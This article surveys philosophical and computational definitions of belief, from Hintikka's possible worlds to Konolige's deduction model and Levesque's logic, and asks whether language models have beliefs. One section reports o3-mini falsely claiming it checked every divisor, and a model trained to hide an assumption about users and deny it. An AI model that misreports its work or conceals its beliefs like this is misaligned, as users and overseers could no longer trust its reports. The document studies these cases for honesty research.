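# Defining belief for AI systems: stored sentences, bounded proof and degrees of confidence

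## What it means to say that a machine believes something

Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the state of taking something to be the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a belief need not involve reflection or doubt, since people believe that they have heads, or that a coffee mug is on the desk, without thinking about it. Artificial intelligence researchers mean different things when they say that a machine believes something. Some mean that a program has a certain sentence stored in it. Others mean that the program could prove the sentence with limited time or memory. Still others mean that a program believes something to the degree that it is confident of it.

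Researchers developed these definitions for programs whose builders knew where the sentences were stored. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such store of sentences. Engineers train them on vast amounts of text, much of it contradictory, and philosophers still dispute whether the trained models have beliefs.

### Lies and mistakes

The choice of definition matters when somebody accuses an AI system of lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) adopt a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Their example is a model that engineers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It could produce the same output because the training changed its belief, or because the training instilled a reflex with no belief behind it.

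*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty for language models, rests on the same separation. It defines accuracy as the match between a model's beliefs and the truth, and honesty as the match between its statements and its beliefs, so a model that repeats a misconception it believes is inaccurate but honest. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) expresses this separation in logic. A speaker's honesty depends on the speaker's belief base, the finite set of sentences that a system stores as true and uses as premises, while truth depends on a separate belief base that represents the environment. Because of how it defines belief, the formal model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a sentence nor its negation, and so it cannot describe someone who talks without having any view on the matter.

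Halstead and Westover describe a single answer that contains both a mistake and an apparent lie. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model, a short program that factors a number by trying one possible divisor after another, and told it to carry out every step by hand for 6,340,427. A comment in the code implied that the number was prime. The model answered that it was prime and that it had skipped nothing. Both statements were false. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, and a summary of the model's reasoning showed that it made a few quick checks, acknowledged that steps were missing, and then decided to tell the user the opposite. The first falsehood looks like a mistake and the second like a lie only because the reasoning seems to show what the model took to be true. Halstead and Westover chose the example because it is blunt, but they also consider a more innocent reading, in which the request for some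 2,500 manual checks was so absurd that the model took it as an invitation to pretend.

Pretending is a separate difficulty, because not every utterance is an assertion. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies that the speaker believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models on sentences of this kind. Overall the models accepted them less often than coherent sentences and more often than contradictions, as people do. When the imagined speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering, compared with 6 points for an ordinary coherent sentence.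 The models can therefore distinguish assertion from recitation in someone else's speech, but this does not show whether their own output is assertion or recitation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider it unclear whether a model instructed to play a deceptive character is deceiving anyone.

### Sentences, propositions and inference rules

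The sentence "8,191 is prime" is a more manageable example because the number is smaller than o3-mini's. A prime is a whole number above 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. If 8,191 were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be at most its square root, which is about 90.5, so it is enough to try the 24 primes up to 89. Each leaves a remainder (for example, 7 leaves 1 and 89 leaves 3), so the sentence is true. Someone who has never seen the number may have no idea whether it is prime, even though the rules of arithmetic determine the answer before anyone does a division.

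A sentence is a string of symbols that expresses a proposition. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do. Most contemporary philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition. A computer program, however, works on symbols, and a program that stores the English sentence does not automatically store the German one.

An inference rule permits a step from sentences of a certain shape to a new sentence. The best known, modus ponens, leads from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". For example, once 24 divisions have established that no prime up to 89 divides 8,191, modus ponens takes one step from that fact and "if no prime up to 89 divides 8,191, then 8,191 is prime" to the conclusion that 8,191 is prime. The deductive closure of a set of sentences under given rules is the set together with everything that can be derived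 from it by those rules. Even a few sentences can have an infinite closure.

### Hintikka's definition and logical omniscience

The most influential formal definition of belief uses possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be, rather than stored sentences. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published it in 1962, in *Knowledge and Belief*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains possible worlds with the case of Zoe, who wonders what is in her yard. There may or may not be a hen, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she can hear, and she knows that the hen always clucks and that the dog never barks. She hears clucking, which leaves her two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with a hen alone.

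On Hintikka's definition, an agent believes whatever is true in every world that it considers possible. Zoe believes that there is a hen, since both remaining worlds contain one. She has no belief either way about the dog. Logicians write sRt to say that an agent in world s considers world t possible, and the definition then reads:

B(φ) is true in s if and only if φ is true in every t such that sRt.

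Knowledge has the same form, but the actual world must always be among those the agent considers possible. Belief does not have this requirement, so it can be false. If the clucking came from a recording, Zoe would falsely believe that a hen was there.

The definition has an undesirable consequence when applied to real agents. Suppose an agent believes every sentence in a set Γ, and a sentence A follows logically from Γ.

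1. Every sentence in Γ is true in every world that the agent considers possible.
2. Because A follows from Γ, A is true in every world in which all of Γ is true.
3. So A is true in every world that the agent considers possible, and the agent believes A.

The agent thus believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however remote, a property called logical omniscience. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard basic principles about the counting numbers, knows all its theorems. One of these theorems is that 8,191 is prime. An omniscient agent that believes the axioms believes this without doing any division, and it already has the correct belief about whether 6,340,427 is prime.

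People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Parikh cites a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got the price of the ball wrong. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which the students could surely have worked out. Logical omniscience would also make anyone with conflicting beliefs believe everything, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

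Hintikka recognized this problem and in 1975 proposed admitting "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed, according to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also titled *Epistemic Logic*. If an agent considers possible a world where 8,191 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, it does not believe that the number is prime. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that this attempt and another of Hintikka's both fail. Computer scientists have often instead reinterpreted the definition as describing implicit belief: whatever would be true if everything the agent explicitly believes were true. Explicit belief, what the agent actively holds true, then needs its own definition, and Hector Levesque's logic of 1984 was an early attempt to supply one.

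### Six uses of the word in AI

By the end of the 1980s, the word "belief" had so many technical senses that the computer scientist Robert Hadley sorted them into six groups in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI* (1989).

1. Stored sentences: an agent believes exactly the sentences in its belief base, so it can believe "Mary has a brother" without believing "Mary has a male sibling".
2. Thought contents: an agent believes the thought that a sentence expresses, and differently worded sentences can express the same thought.
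3. Information: an agent believes a sentence if its belief base contains that sentence or a logically equivalent one, such as "if not Q, then not P" for "if P, then Q".
4. What a tractable logic derives: an agent believes a sentence if its belief base contains it, or if a logic designed to keep the computation feasible derives it from sentences in the base.
5. What the agent could prove within time T: an agent believes a sentence if its belief base contains it, or if the agent could prove it from the base in a specified logic before the time T runs out.
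6. Degrees of confidence: to believe a proposition is to give it a subjective probability, an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

A program whose belief base contains the definition of a prime and the rules of division, but nothing about 8,191, does not believe in the first sense that 8,191 is prime. It does believe this in the fifth sense, provided that T allows 24 divisions and the short argument from their results to the conclusion. In the sixth sense, it may have a credence, a number from 0 to 1, of 0.3 before the first division and a higher one after each prime that does not divide 8,191.

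Hadley thought the six groups were not all arguing about the same thing. Some wanted a convenient tool. Andrew Haas, for example, worked with stored sentences because they made it possible to build planning systems. People who spoke of thought contents mostly wanted a true account of belief. Hadley complained that AI researchers seldom made clear which of the two they were offering. The uses can also be combined. A program can store the sentence "P is 74% likely" in an ordinary belief base, and we still have to ask what else it believes as a result.

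### What a language model contains

All of this assumes a belief base, or at least an agent whose information somebody can describe. A language model is a different kind of object, built around a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word, in text that people have written. That text includes encyclopedias, novels, textbooks and the wrong answers that students post online. To predict it well, the model must continue each text in its own style and with its own kind of claims, whether it is a textbook or a conspiracy theory. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, but nobody writes a list of sentences into it and marks them as true at any stage.

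Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose that after the question "Is 8,191 prime?" the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9. That number is the probability of a word. We need an argument to treat it as the model's degree of confidence that 8,191 is prime, since the model might give the same number because it tends to agree with whoever asks.

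The model computes these probabilities from the incoming text through many layers of calculation. Researchers can record this internal activity and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from it, such as whether a statement is true. This method offers evidence about belief that does not depend on the model's output, but it leaves open what the probe has learned to recognise.

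A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its context window changes. The context window is the text currently available to the model, including instructions and the conversation so far. It helps to distinguish the model, meaning the fixed weights, from an instance, meaning those weights combined with a particular text in the context window. Two instances of one model can give opposite answers to the same question. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answers elsewhere may be honest in its own context. A sentence that begins "the model believes" may therefore be true of only some instances.

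Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* describes how the o-series, which includes o3-mini, is trained to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This makes a large difference in arithmetic. A model that must answer at once can use only what its weights yield in a single pass for each token, whereas one that reasons in writing can do the 24 divisions one after another, with each result in its context window when it begins the next.

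Written reasoning can also expose a belief that the answer conceals. Cooney and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights, to assume that every user is a woman and to deny doing so. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information. Across 13 models trained to hide something, a judge that read the reasoning distinguished lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods that relied on internal activity or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favors the judge because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their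 reasoning.

### Five questions for any definition

Definitions made for such different systems are hard to compare directly, but the same five questions apply to each definition, whether it was written for a robot with a belief base or for a chatbot.

1. What does the system believe: sentences, propositions or something else? 8,191 equals 2¹³ − 1, and a system might accept "8,191 is prime" while rejecting "2¹³ − 1 is prime".
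2. What follows automatically? A system that believes the results of all 24 divisions may or may not count as believing the conclusion before it has drawn it.
3. Does belief come in degrees, and if so, is there a belief threshold, a credence above which the system believes something outright?
4. What happens under contradiction? Imagine that the system also accepts the false equation 8,191 = 90 × 91. It might then believe everything or drop one of the two claims, or it might carry on with both and never bring them together.
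5. What ties belief to action? Hadley suggested that a sentence belongs in the belief base only if the agent is willing to use it as a premise when it plans what to do. Parikh looks for beliefs in an agent's choices, including the bets it accepts and the sentences it agrees to. A program that needs a prime and picks 8,191 passes a test of this kind; one that prints "8,191 is prime" and goes on looking for a prime does not.

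## Stored sentences and fixed rules: Konolige's robot

On the simplest definition, a system believes exactly the sentences in its belief base. If a household robot stores "The key is in the drawer", it believes that sentence until something deletes it, and anyone who can read the robot's memory can list everything it believes.

However, anyone reading that memory has to know which part holds the beliefs, because the same robot may store recipes, a visitor's remarks and the text of a novel without believing any of them. Pointing to the part called the "belief base" seems circular, because it explains belief by appeal to belief. Hadley's test, whether the robot plans with the sentence as a premise, can avoid this circularity. The robot goes to the drawer because it plans with the stored sentence about the drawer, but it does not act on a line about a key in the novel. To pass the test, the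 robot must be able to interpret the sentence, at least well enough to connect the word "drawer" with something it can open. Hadley observed that most AI researchers did not ask whether their systems could do that.

The simplest definition also gives the robot very few beliefs. If the robot stores "The key is in the drawer" and "If the key is in the drawer, then the key is in the kitchen", it does not believe that the key is in the kitchen until it stores that sentence too.

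### A base and a set of rules

Kurt Konolige kept the stored sentences and added inference. In the deduction model, which Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, proposed for robots and other artificial agents, a belief system has a base and a set of rules, and it works like this:

1. The base holds the sentences that the robot starts from, written in some internal language.
2. Each inference rule takes a fixed, finite number of premises, and a computer can apply it. The rules must be sound, which means that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. They need not be complete, so some logical consequences of the base may be out of their reach.
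3. Another part of the robot, such as its planner, submits a sentence as a query. The belief system tries to derive the sentence from the base, and the robot believes the sentence if a derivation exists.
4. The beliefs are closed under the rules. If the robot believes the premises of one of its rules, it also believes the conclusion, however many steps came before.

The robot believes a sentence φ if and only if it can derive φ from its base Δ using its rules R. The robot in the kitchen needs only one rule, modus ponens, to believe that the key is there.

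The model does not guarantee an answer to every query in finite time. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has rules that can derive every logical consequence of a base. A program that searches with these rules will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. A planner needs answers about the robot's beliefs in finite time, so the builder of a practical robot has to choose weaker rules or a simpler language.

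Weaker rules also avoid logical omniscience. Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two chess programs that reason as if they were omniscient. They agree that they know the rules of chess, infer that they know whether White can force a win, and conclude that there is no reason to play. But no foreseeable computer could search the whole game to find out. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige 1984), a revised version of his Stanford thesis, proves a correspondence between the deduction model and possible-worlds models. The two coincide when the robot's rules are complete, so Hintikka's omniscient agent is a special case of the deduction model.

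### A limit inside the rule

A robot with good rules may still run out of time. The obvious remedy is a global limit on effort, such as an instruction to give up after two steps. Take a robot whose only rule is modus ponens, with this base:

p, p → q, q → r, r → s

Without a limit, the robot derives q, then r, then s. With a limit of two steps it reaches r and stops. It now believes r and r → s, and modus ponens is one of its rules, yet it does not believe s. The closure property has failed, and an observer who knows the base and the rules can no longer work out the beliefs from them. Konolige rejected global limits and instead built a local limit into the rule itself. Each sentence carries a counter D for the steps behind it, starting at 0 for base sentences, and the weakened rule reads:

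from D(k) ∧ φ and D(l) ∧ (φ → ψ), infer D(k + l + 1) ∧ ψ, provided that k + l + 1 ≤ n.

The sign ∧ means "and", and n is the limit. The counter adds the steps used to derive each premise, plus one for the new step. In the example, q gets 1, r gets 2 and s gets 3.

| Limit n | What the robot believes |
|---|---|
| 0 | the four base sentences |
| 1 | the base and q |
| 2 | the base, q and r |
| 3 or more | the base, q, r and s |

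At a limit of 2, the robot still does not believe s, but closure holds again because the robot believes everything its weakened rule can derive. That rule does not permit the step from r to s, which would bring the counter to 3.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, object that the repair violates Konolige's own requirement of soundness. The counter is part of the sentence that the robot believes, and the truth of D(1) and D(0) does not make D(2) true. The rule is sound only if D has a special meaning inside the robot's beliefs that it lacks in ours, and then it is hard to tell what beliefs we are attributing to the robot. The language also allows meaningless sentences such as "D(5) ∧ P(b) ∧ D(8)", which attach two counters to one claim. As bookkeeping, the counter describes a limited reasoner exactly, but the difficulty comes from treating it as something the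 robot believes.

### Contradictions that the robot cannot find

Adding the sentence "not s" to the same base makes it logically inconsistent, because the five sentences cannot all be true. With a limit of 2, though, the robot never derives s, so the base is still deductively consistent, meaning that the robot's own rules derive no contradiction from it. If the rules are sound, a logically consistent base is always deductively consistent, but the reverse does not hold.

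Lifting the limit does not always help. Consider a robot that can apply modus ponens without limit and stores three sentences: "If the door is locked, the lab is empty", "If the door is not locked, the lab is empty" and "The lab is not empty". A person sees the conflict by considering both cases. The robot has no rule for reasoning by cases, and it cannot apply modus ponens because it believes neither that the door is locked nor that it is not locked. It will therefore never find the conflict, however long it searches.

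Even if the robot derives a contradiction, it need not believe unrelated sentences as a result. At a limit of 3, the first robot believes both s and "not s", but it cannot use modus ponens to derive "The moon is made of cheese" from those two sentences. It would need a further rule, which the builder can leave out.

### One robot's model of another

A robot that works with others needs beliefs about their beliefs. In the deduction model, the robot represents another robot as a second belief system with its own base and rules. Suppose robot A believes that robot B believes p and p → q. To find out whether B believes q, A adds both sentences to the base in its model of B and applies B's rules. If the rules derive q, A concludes that B believes q. B's rules may be weaker than A's, so A can recognise that B will miss a conclusion that is obvious to A.

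It is harder for A to show that B does not believe a sentence q. B might have learned q from a source A doesn't know about, so failing to derive q is informative only if A knows every sentence in B's base. Konolige's thesis addresses this with a theory of "circumscriptive ignorance", which expresses what an agent does not know by limiting the information available to it.

Nested systems also make it harder to build a robot that answers every query in finite time. A query to A may start another inside its model of B, which may itself contain a model of A or of a third robot, and all of these searches must end. If A's model of B has complete rules for first-order logic, the search inside it may run forever when q does not follow. A then never answers, however simple its own rules are. Whether a sentence follows in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such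 question correctly in finite time.

### The objection from fine grain

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, thought that treating beliefs as sentences made them too fine-grained. On that view, a robot that stores "p or q" but not "q or p" believes only the first, although the two differ only in word order. Levesque concluded that a definition of explicit belief should depend on what sentences mean rather than how they are written.

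The builder can solve this problem in Konolige's model by giving the robot a rule that swaps the two halves of an "or" sentence, but must then decide case by case which rewordings the robot recognises. Hadley reported that researchers disagreed about which rewordings to allow. Some insisted that "p or q" and "q or p" are interchangeable, while others hesitated to say that even the simplest logical transformation preserves belief. He added that any logic teacher has met students who believe "p or q" but not the equivalent sentence "It is not the case that both p and q are false".

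Distinguishing beliefs by their wording is sometimes an advantage. Hadley gives the example of a child, Becky, who believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and has never heard the name Sam Clemens. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so on some theories "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Sam Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" express one proposition, yet Becky seems to believe only the first. An account based on stored sentences handles this case easily, because one sentence can be stored without the other. It works less well when a robot has to talk to others, since a robot that cannot think of its own plan in different words will not recognise the plan when a colleague describes it that way.

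### Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine

The computer scientists Aaron Kaplan and Lenhart Schubert made the reasoning mechanism adjustable because they held that people believe whatever they can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will maintain that they knew the answer all along, even if they had never considered the question. Asked whether 97 is prime, they will say that they worked it out and now know it. The boundary between the two cases depends on the mechanism that stores and retrieves a person's information, and Kaplan and Schubert saw no reason to expect that a short list of logical conditions could describe it.

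They therefore define a belief machine by two operations. TELL takes the machine's current state and a new sentence, and returns the next state. ASK takes a state and a sentence, and must return yes or no in finite time, which Konolige's model does not require. An agent believes a sentence if ASK returns yes for that sentence in the machine's current state. The machine may store sentences, maps or anything else, and it may reject a sentence given to it by TELL.

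This freedom raises the question of when one agent can predict another by simulation, as robot A did with robot B. Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have the same kind of machine and prove that the method is reliable under three constraints:

- Closure: telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- Finite basis: whatever the machine's history, a fresh machine could reach the same beliefs from a finite list of sentences, accepting each without giving up an earlier belief.
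- Commutativity: the order of such a list makes no difference.

To prove this, suppose that Mary believes φ, and that a fresh machine told only φ answers yes to ψ. The finite-basis constraint implies that some list of sentences gives a fresh machine exactly Mary's beliefs. Closure implies that telling this machine φ after the list changes none of its beliefs. Commutativity implies that it would have the same beliefs if it were told φ first. In that case it would believe ψ from the start and give up no beliefs as it was told the rest. So Mary believes ψ.

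Konolige's plain step limit breaks the closure constraint. With a limit of 2, the robot already believes r, but if someone tells it r, that sentence enters the base without using any steps, and the robot can then derive s within the limit. The proof also excludes a good deal of everyday reasoning, because machines that jump to conclusions and later withdraw them cannot satisfy the other two constraints together.

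Their example machine, which meets the constraints, rewrites each sentence into a standard form made of "or" clauses and answers yes to a query if stored clauses cover it. Told "p or q", it also accepts "q or p", so it handles Levesque's example correctly. But told p and p → q, it answers no to q, since neither stored clause covers q by itself. For the same reason, it fails on a case that Kaplan and Schubert use against other theories, in which anyone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog. The machine is only an illustration, and a machine that applied modus ponens to simple sentences like these until nothing new appeared would also meet the constraints. So the constraints make simulation reliable but do not determine which inferences should count as effortless.

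Kaplan and Schubert also argue that their model suits actual programs better than Konolige's. Few programs apply their rules exhaustively, and most have a control mechanism that determines which rule to try next and when to stop. A belief machine includes that mechanism, whereas the deduction model can only approximate it with complicated rules. Some belief machines cannot be modelled with any finite set of Konolige's rules, even if they never reject a sentence.

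### Agents that reason incorrectly

Konolige's robots can miss valid conclusions but never draw invalid ones, whereas people do both. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (2026) drops the requirement that inference be sound. Each agent has a belief base, which holds its explicit beliefs, and a closure function, which takes any set of sentences to everything the agent would infer from it. The output must include the original sentences, applying the function again must add nothing new, and adding sentences to the input must never remove any from the output. The function may be incomplete, incorrect or both, and it may differ between agents.

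One of Gutsche's examples is a shopper who believes that a subscription saves money. The subscription costs €10 a month and halves all prices, and the shopper spends €100 a year at the reduced prices. The same purchases would cost €200 without the subscription, but with it the shopper pays €220 a year in total. The shopper has all the figures but has not added them up.

In another example, Alice finds a restaurant cheap and believes that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that whatever Bob finds cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs conflict, but Alice may never combine them if she considers one question at a time. When she asks how she would classify the restaurant herself, she infers that it is not expensive. When she asks how Bob would classify it, she infers that he finds it cheap. She never goes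 on to infer from Bob's verdict that the restaurant is expensive by her standards, and her closure function omits that step.

The second condition on closure functions also excludes the plain step limit, since a second round of two steps would take the robot from r to s. Gutsche suggests that the approach could extend to arbitrary functions, which would admit agents with such a limit.

### Changing the base

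When a robot learns it was wrong, it has to give up some of its beliefs. The standard theory of how it should do this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents beliefs as a set closed under logical consequence. To accept new information p, the agent first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply "not p", then adds p and everything that follows from p and the remaining beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the closed set as a record of what people are committed to believing rather than what they actually believe.

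A closed set, however, is full of trivial consequences that have the same status as the beliefs they follow from. If it contains "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", it also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The alternative, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop, is to change only the base and drop derived beliefs that lose their support. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows the difference. Let p be "The Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q be "Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". Abe's base contains p and q. Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q". Their closed sets are identical, because each base implies everything in the other. Then both learn that p is false. Abe drops p and still believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy. Bob drops p but keeps "p if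 and only if q", so he now believes that she will not. AGM can reproduce this result only by adding a separate record of which beliefs each man would rather keep.

Contradictions are also easier to repair in a base than in a closed set. In classical logic, an inconsistent closed set contains every sentence, so all such sets are identical and give no indication of which sentences to remove. Inconsistent bases differ from one another, and an agent can restore consistency by removing the sentences it values least.

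Both theories still use full logical consequence to test for conflict. If somebody tells a robot with the base p, p → q, q → r, r → s that s is false, Hansson's method requires it to give up at least one of the four sentences. A robot with a limit of 2 does not detect the conflict and stores "not s" beside them. Kaplan and Schubert's example machine does the same, because it discards old clauses only when ASK reveals a clash. Gutsche, who points out that classical revision theory assumes that conflicts are detected, leaves to future work how agents with incomplete reasoning revise their beliefs.

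## Explicit and implicit belief: Levesque's logic

Levesque wanted a definition of belief that depends on what sentences mean, as Hintikka's does, without making the agent omniscient. His 1984 logic has two operators. Bα means that the agent explicitly believes α, and Lα means that it implicitly believes α. Levesque dropped omniscience for B but kept it for L, where it is harmless because L describes what follows from the agent's beliefs, whether or not the agent has noticed.

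### Situations

A possible world makes every sentence either true or false, and never both. Levesque defined B using situations, which can be partial and leave some questions open. They can also be incoherent and support both a sentence and its negation. Suppose a household robot has only two notes, "The key is in the drawer" and "The key is not in the drawer." They describe a situation that is incoherent about whether the key is in the drawer and partial about the kitchen, which neither note mentions.

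Each situation supports the truth of a basic sentence, its falsity, both or neither. Three rules extend this to longer sentences:

- A situation supports the truth of "not α" if it supports the falsity of α, and the falsity of "not α" if it supports the truth of α.
- It supports the truth of "α or β" if it supports the truth of at least one of them, and the falsity of "α or β" if it supports the falsity of both.
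- It supports the truth of "α and β" if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity of "α and β" if it supports the falsity of at least one.

"If α, then β" is short for "not α, or β". Let E be the set of situations that could be the actual one as far as the agent's explicit beliefs go. The two operators then have these truth conditions:

Bα is true if and only if every situation in E supports the truth of α.

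Lα is true if and only if α is true in every possible world that is compatible with some situation in E.

A world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports. A partial situation is compatible with several worlds, which differ on what the situation leaves open. An incoherent situation is compatible with no world.

### Four failures of omniscience

Levesque showed that each of the following sets is satisfiable, meaning that some model makes all its members true. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

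1. Bp, B(p → q), ¬Bq. The agent's beliefs are not closed under implication.
2. ¬B(p ∨ ¬p). The agent does not believe a certain tautology, a sentence that is true in every possible world.
3. Bp, ¬B(p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q)). The agent believes p but not a logically equivalent sentence.
4. Bp, B¬p, ¬Bq. The agent has contradictory beliefs, but they do not spread to everything.

The two notes provide a model. Let p be "The key is in the drawer" and q "The key is in the kitchen", and let E contain only the situation s that the notes describe. Since s supports both the truth and the falsity of p, Bp and B¬p are true. It does not support q, so Bq is false and the fourth set is satisfied. Because s supports "not p", it also supports p → q, which is short for "not p, or q", so the first set is satisfied. It does not support "q or not q", which satisfies the third set and, with q written for p, the second.

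However, this robot believes both that the key is in the drawer and that it is not. No possible world is compatible with s, so the robot implicitly believes every sentence. Adding a second situation t to E, one that supports only the truth of p and of q, makes the robot's beliefs more sensible. It no longer believes "not p", because t does not support it. It still believes p and p → q, and it still fails to believe q, because s does not support q. But q is true in every world compatible with t, so Lq holds, which means the robot implicitly believes that the key is in the kitchen.

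Even this robot misses the conclusion for a strange reason, which is that it allows for a contradiction. Any situation that supports both p and p → q must support either q or both p and "not p". The robot therefore explicitly believes "Either the key is in the kitchen, or it both is and is not in the drawer", and only the second possibility keeps it from concluding that the key is in the kitchen. People who have not put two facts together are not usually entertaining a contradiction. Kaplan and Schubert made a related complaint with their example of Fido the terrier, arguing that many logics which eliminate omniscience lose obvious conclusions as well as remote ones.

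### What the agent must believe, and how fast a computer can find it

B still obeys a logic, since Bα → Bβ is valid (true in every model) exactly when α entails β in relevance logic, a family of logics in which the premises must bear on the conclusion. In Levesque's language, α entails β exactly when every situation that supports the truth of α also supports the truth of β. An agent believes α when every situation in E supports α, so if α entails β, the agent also believes β. If α does not entail β, some situation supports α but not β, and an agent whose E contains only that situation believes α but not β.

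In Levesque's logic, anyone who believes "p or q" also believes "q or p", which answers his objection to stored sentences. Anyone who believes p and q separately also believes "p and q". But p does not entail "q or not q", and "p and not p" does not entail q.

Entailment is also much easier to compute in the weaker logic. Suppose the belief base and the query are both lists of clauses, where a clause joins basic sentences or their negations with "or". To test whether the base logically implies the query, a program may have to check every combination of truth values, and 20 basic sentences have 1,048,576 combinations. Other methods are often faster, but the problem is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. To test for entailment in Levesque's sense, the program only has to check that each clause in the query contains all the parts of some clause in the base.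 For example, "p or q" entails "p or q or r" but not "p". The work grows roughly with the length of the base times the length of the query.

The gain depends on having the sentences in clausal form, because converting a long sentence into clauses can make it exponentially longer. Converting a base of many short sentences takes little computation.

### Levels of effort

This speed means that the agent cannot count on modus ponens, which most people would expect of any reasoner. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) argue that one kind of explicit belief is not enough, because how hard an agent should think depends on the context. They follow a line of work that replaces B with a series B₀, B₁, B₂, .... An agent believes a sentence at level k if it could confirm the sentence with at most k units of effort.

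One possible unit is the case split, in which the agent considers each possible answer to a question in turn. Konolige's robot had no rule for splitting cases, so it could not work out that the lab was empty, even though this followed both if the door was locked and if it was unlocked. An agent allowed one split reaches the same conclusion in both cases, so it believes at level 1 that the lab is empty. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, give an example with more than two cases. Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and whichever of them is her father is rich. The agent splits on who her father is and finds that Frank is rich in one case, Fred is rich in another, and every other candidate contradicts the base. It therefore believes at level 1 that Frank or Fred is rich.

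Lakemeyer and Levesque (2020), in *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds*, instead measure levels in rounds of resolution, a rule that derives "α or β" from "p or α" and "not p, or β". In each round, the agent applies the rule to every pair of clauses it has. They define the same levels using worlds where a basic sentence may be true, false or both, and each round eliminates some of the worlds where a sentence is both. These worlds block modus ponens, so eliminating them restores it.

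The two units can rank the same inferences differently:

| Base | Conclusion | Level by case splits | Level by resolution rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, p → q, q → r, r → s | s | 0 | 2 |
| p → q, ¬p → q | q | 1 | 1 |
| p ∨ q, p → r, q → r | r | 1 | 2 |

The chain in the first row takes no case splits because that system lets an agent apply modus ponens to simple sentences any number of times without raising the belief level. The level therefore measures effort only relative to a chosen method of reasoning.

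In both systems, an agent with a finite base believes every logical consequence of it at some level, so contradictions are again a problem. With resolution, an agent whose base contains p and "not p" can hold both at level 0 without believing everything, but one round derives a contradiction from them, and from level 1 upwards the agent believes every sentence. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their logic, where enough effort leads from contradictory beliefs to any sentence.

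Levels keep reasoning tractable only if the level is fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues consider a procedure that decides whether an agent believes a sentence at level k in time at most proportional to 2ᵏnᵏ⁺³, where n is the combined length of the base and the query. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but doubling n multiplies the bound by 16 at level 1 and by 64 at level 3. If k is instead part of the input, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists expect to be harder than ordinary logical reasoning with no limit.

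It may seem odd that a limit makes reasoning harder. The reason is that an agent with few case splits has to spend them well. Take a base with these four clauses:

a ∨ b ∨ d, a ∨ ¬b ∨ d, ¬a ∨ c ∨ d, ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d

The base implies d, and two splits are enough to show it. The agent can split on a, and then on b if a is false or on c if a is true. If it splits on b and then on a, it can't derive d where a is true, because it has no split left for c. An unlimited reasoner can split on everything, so the order doesn't matter.

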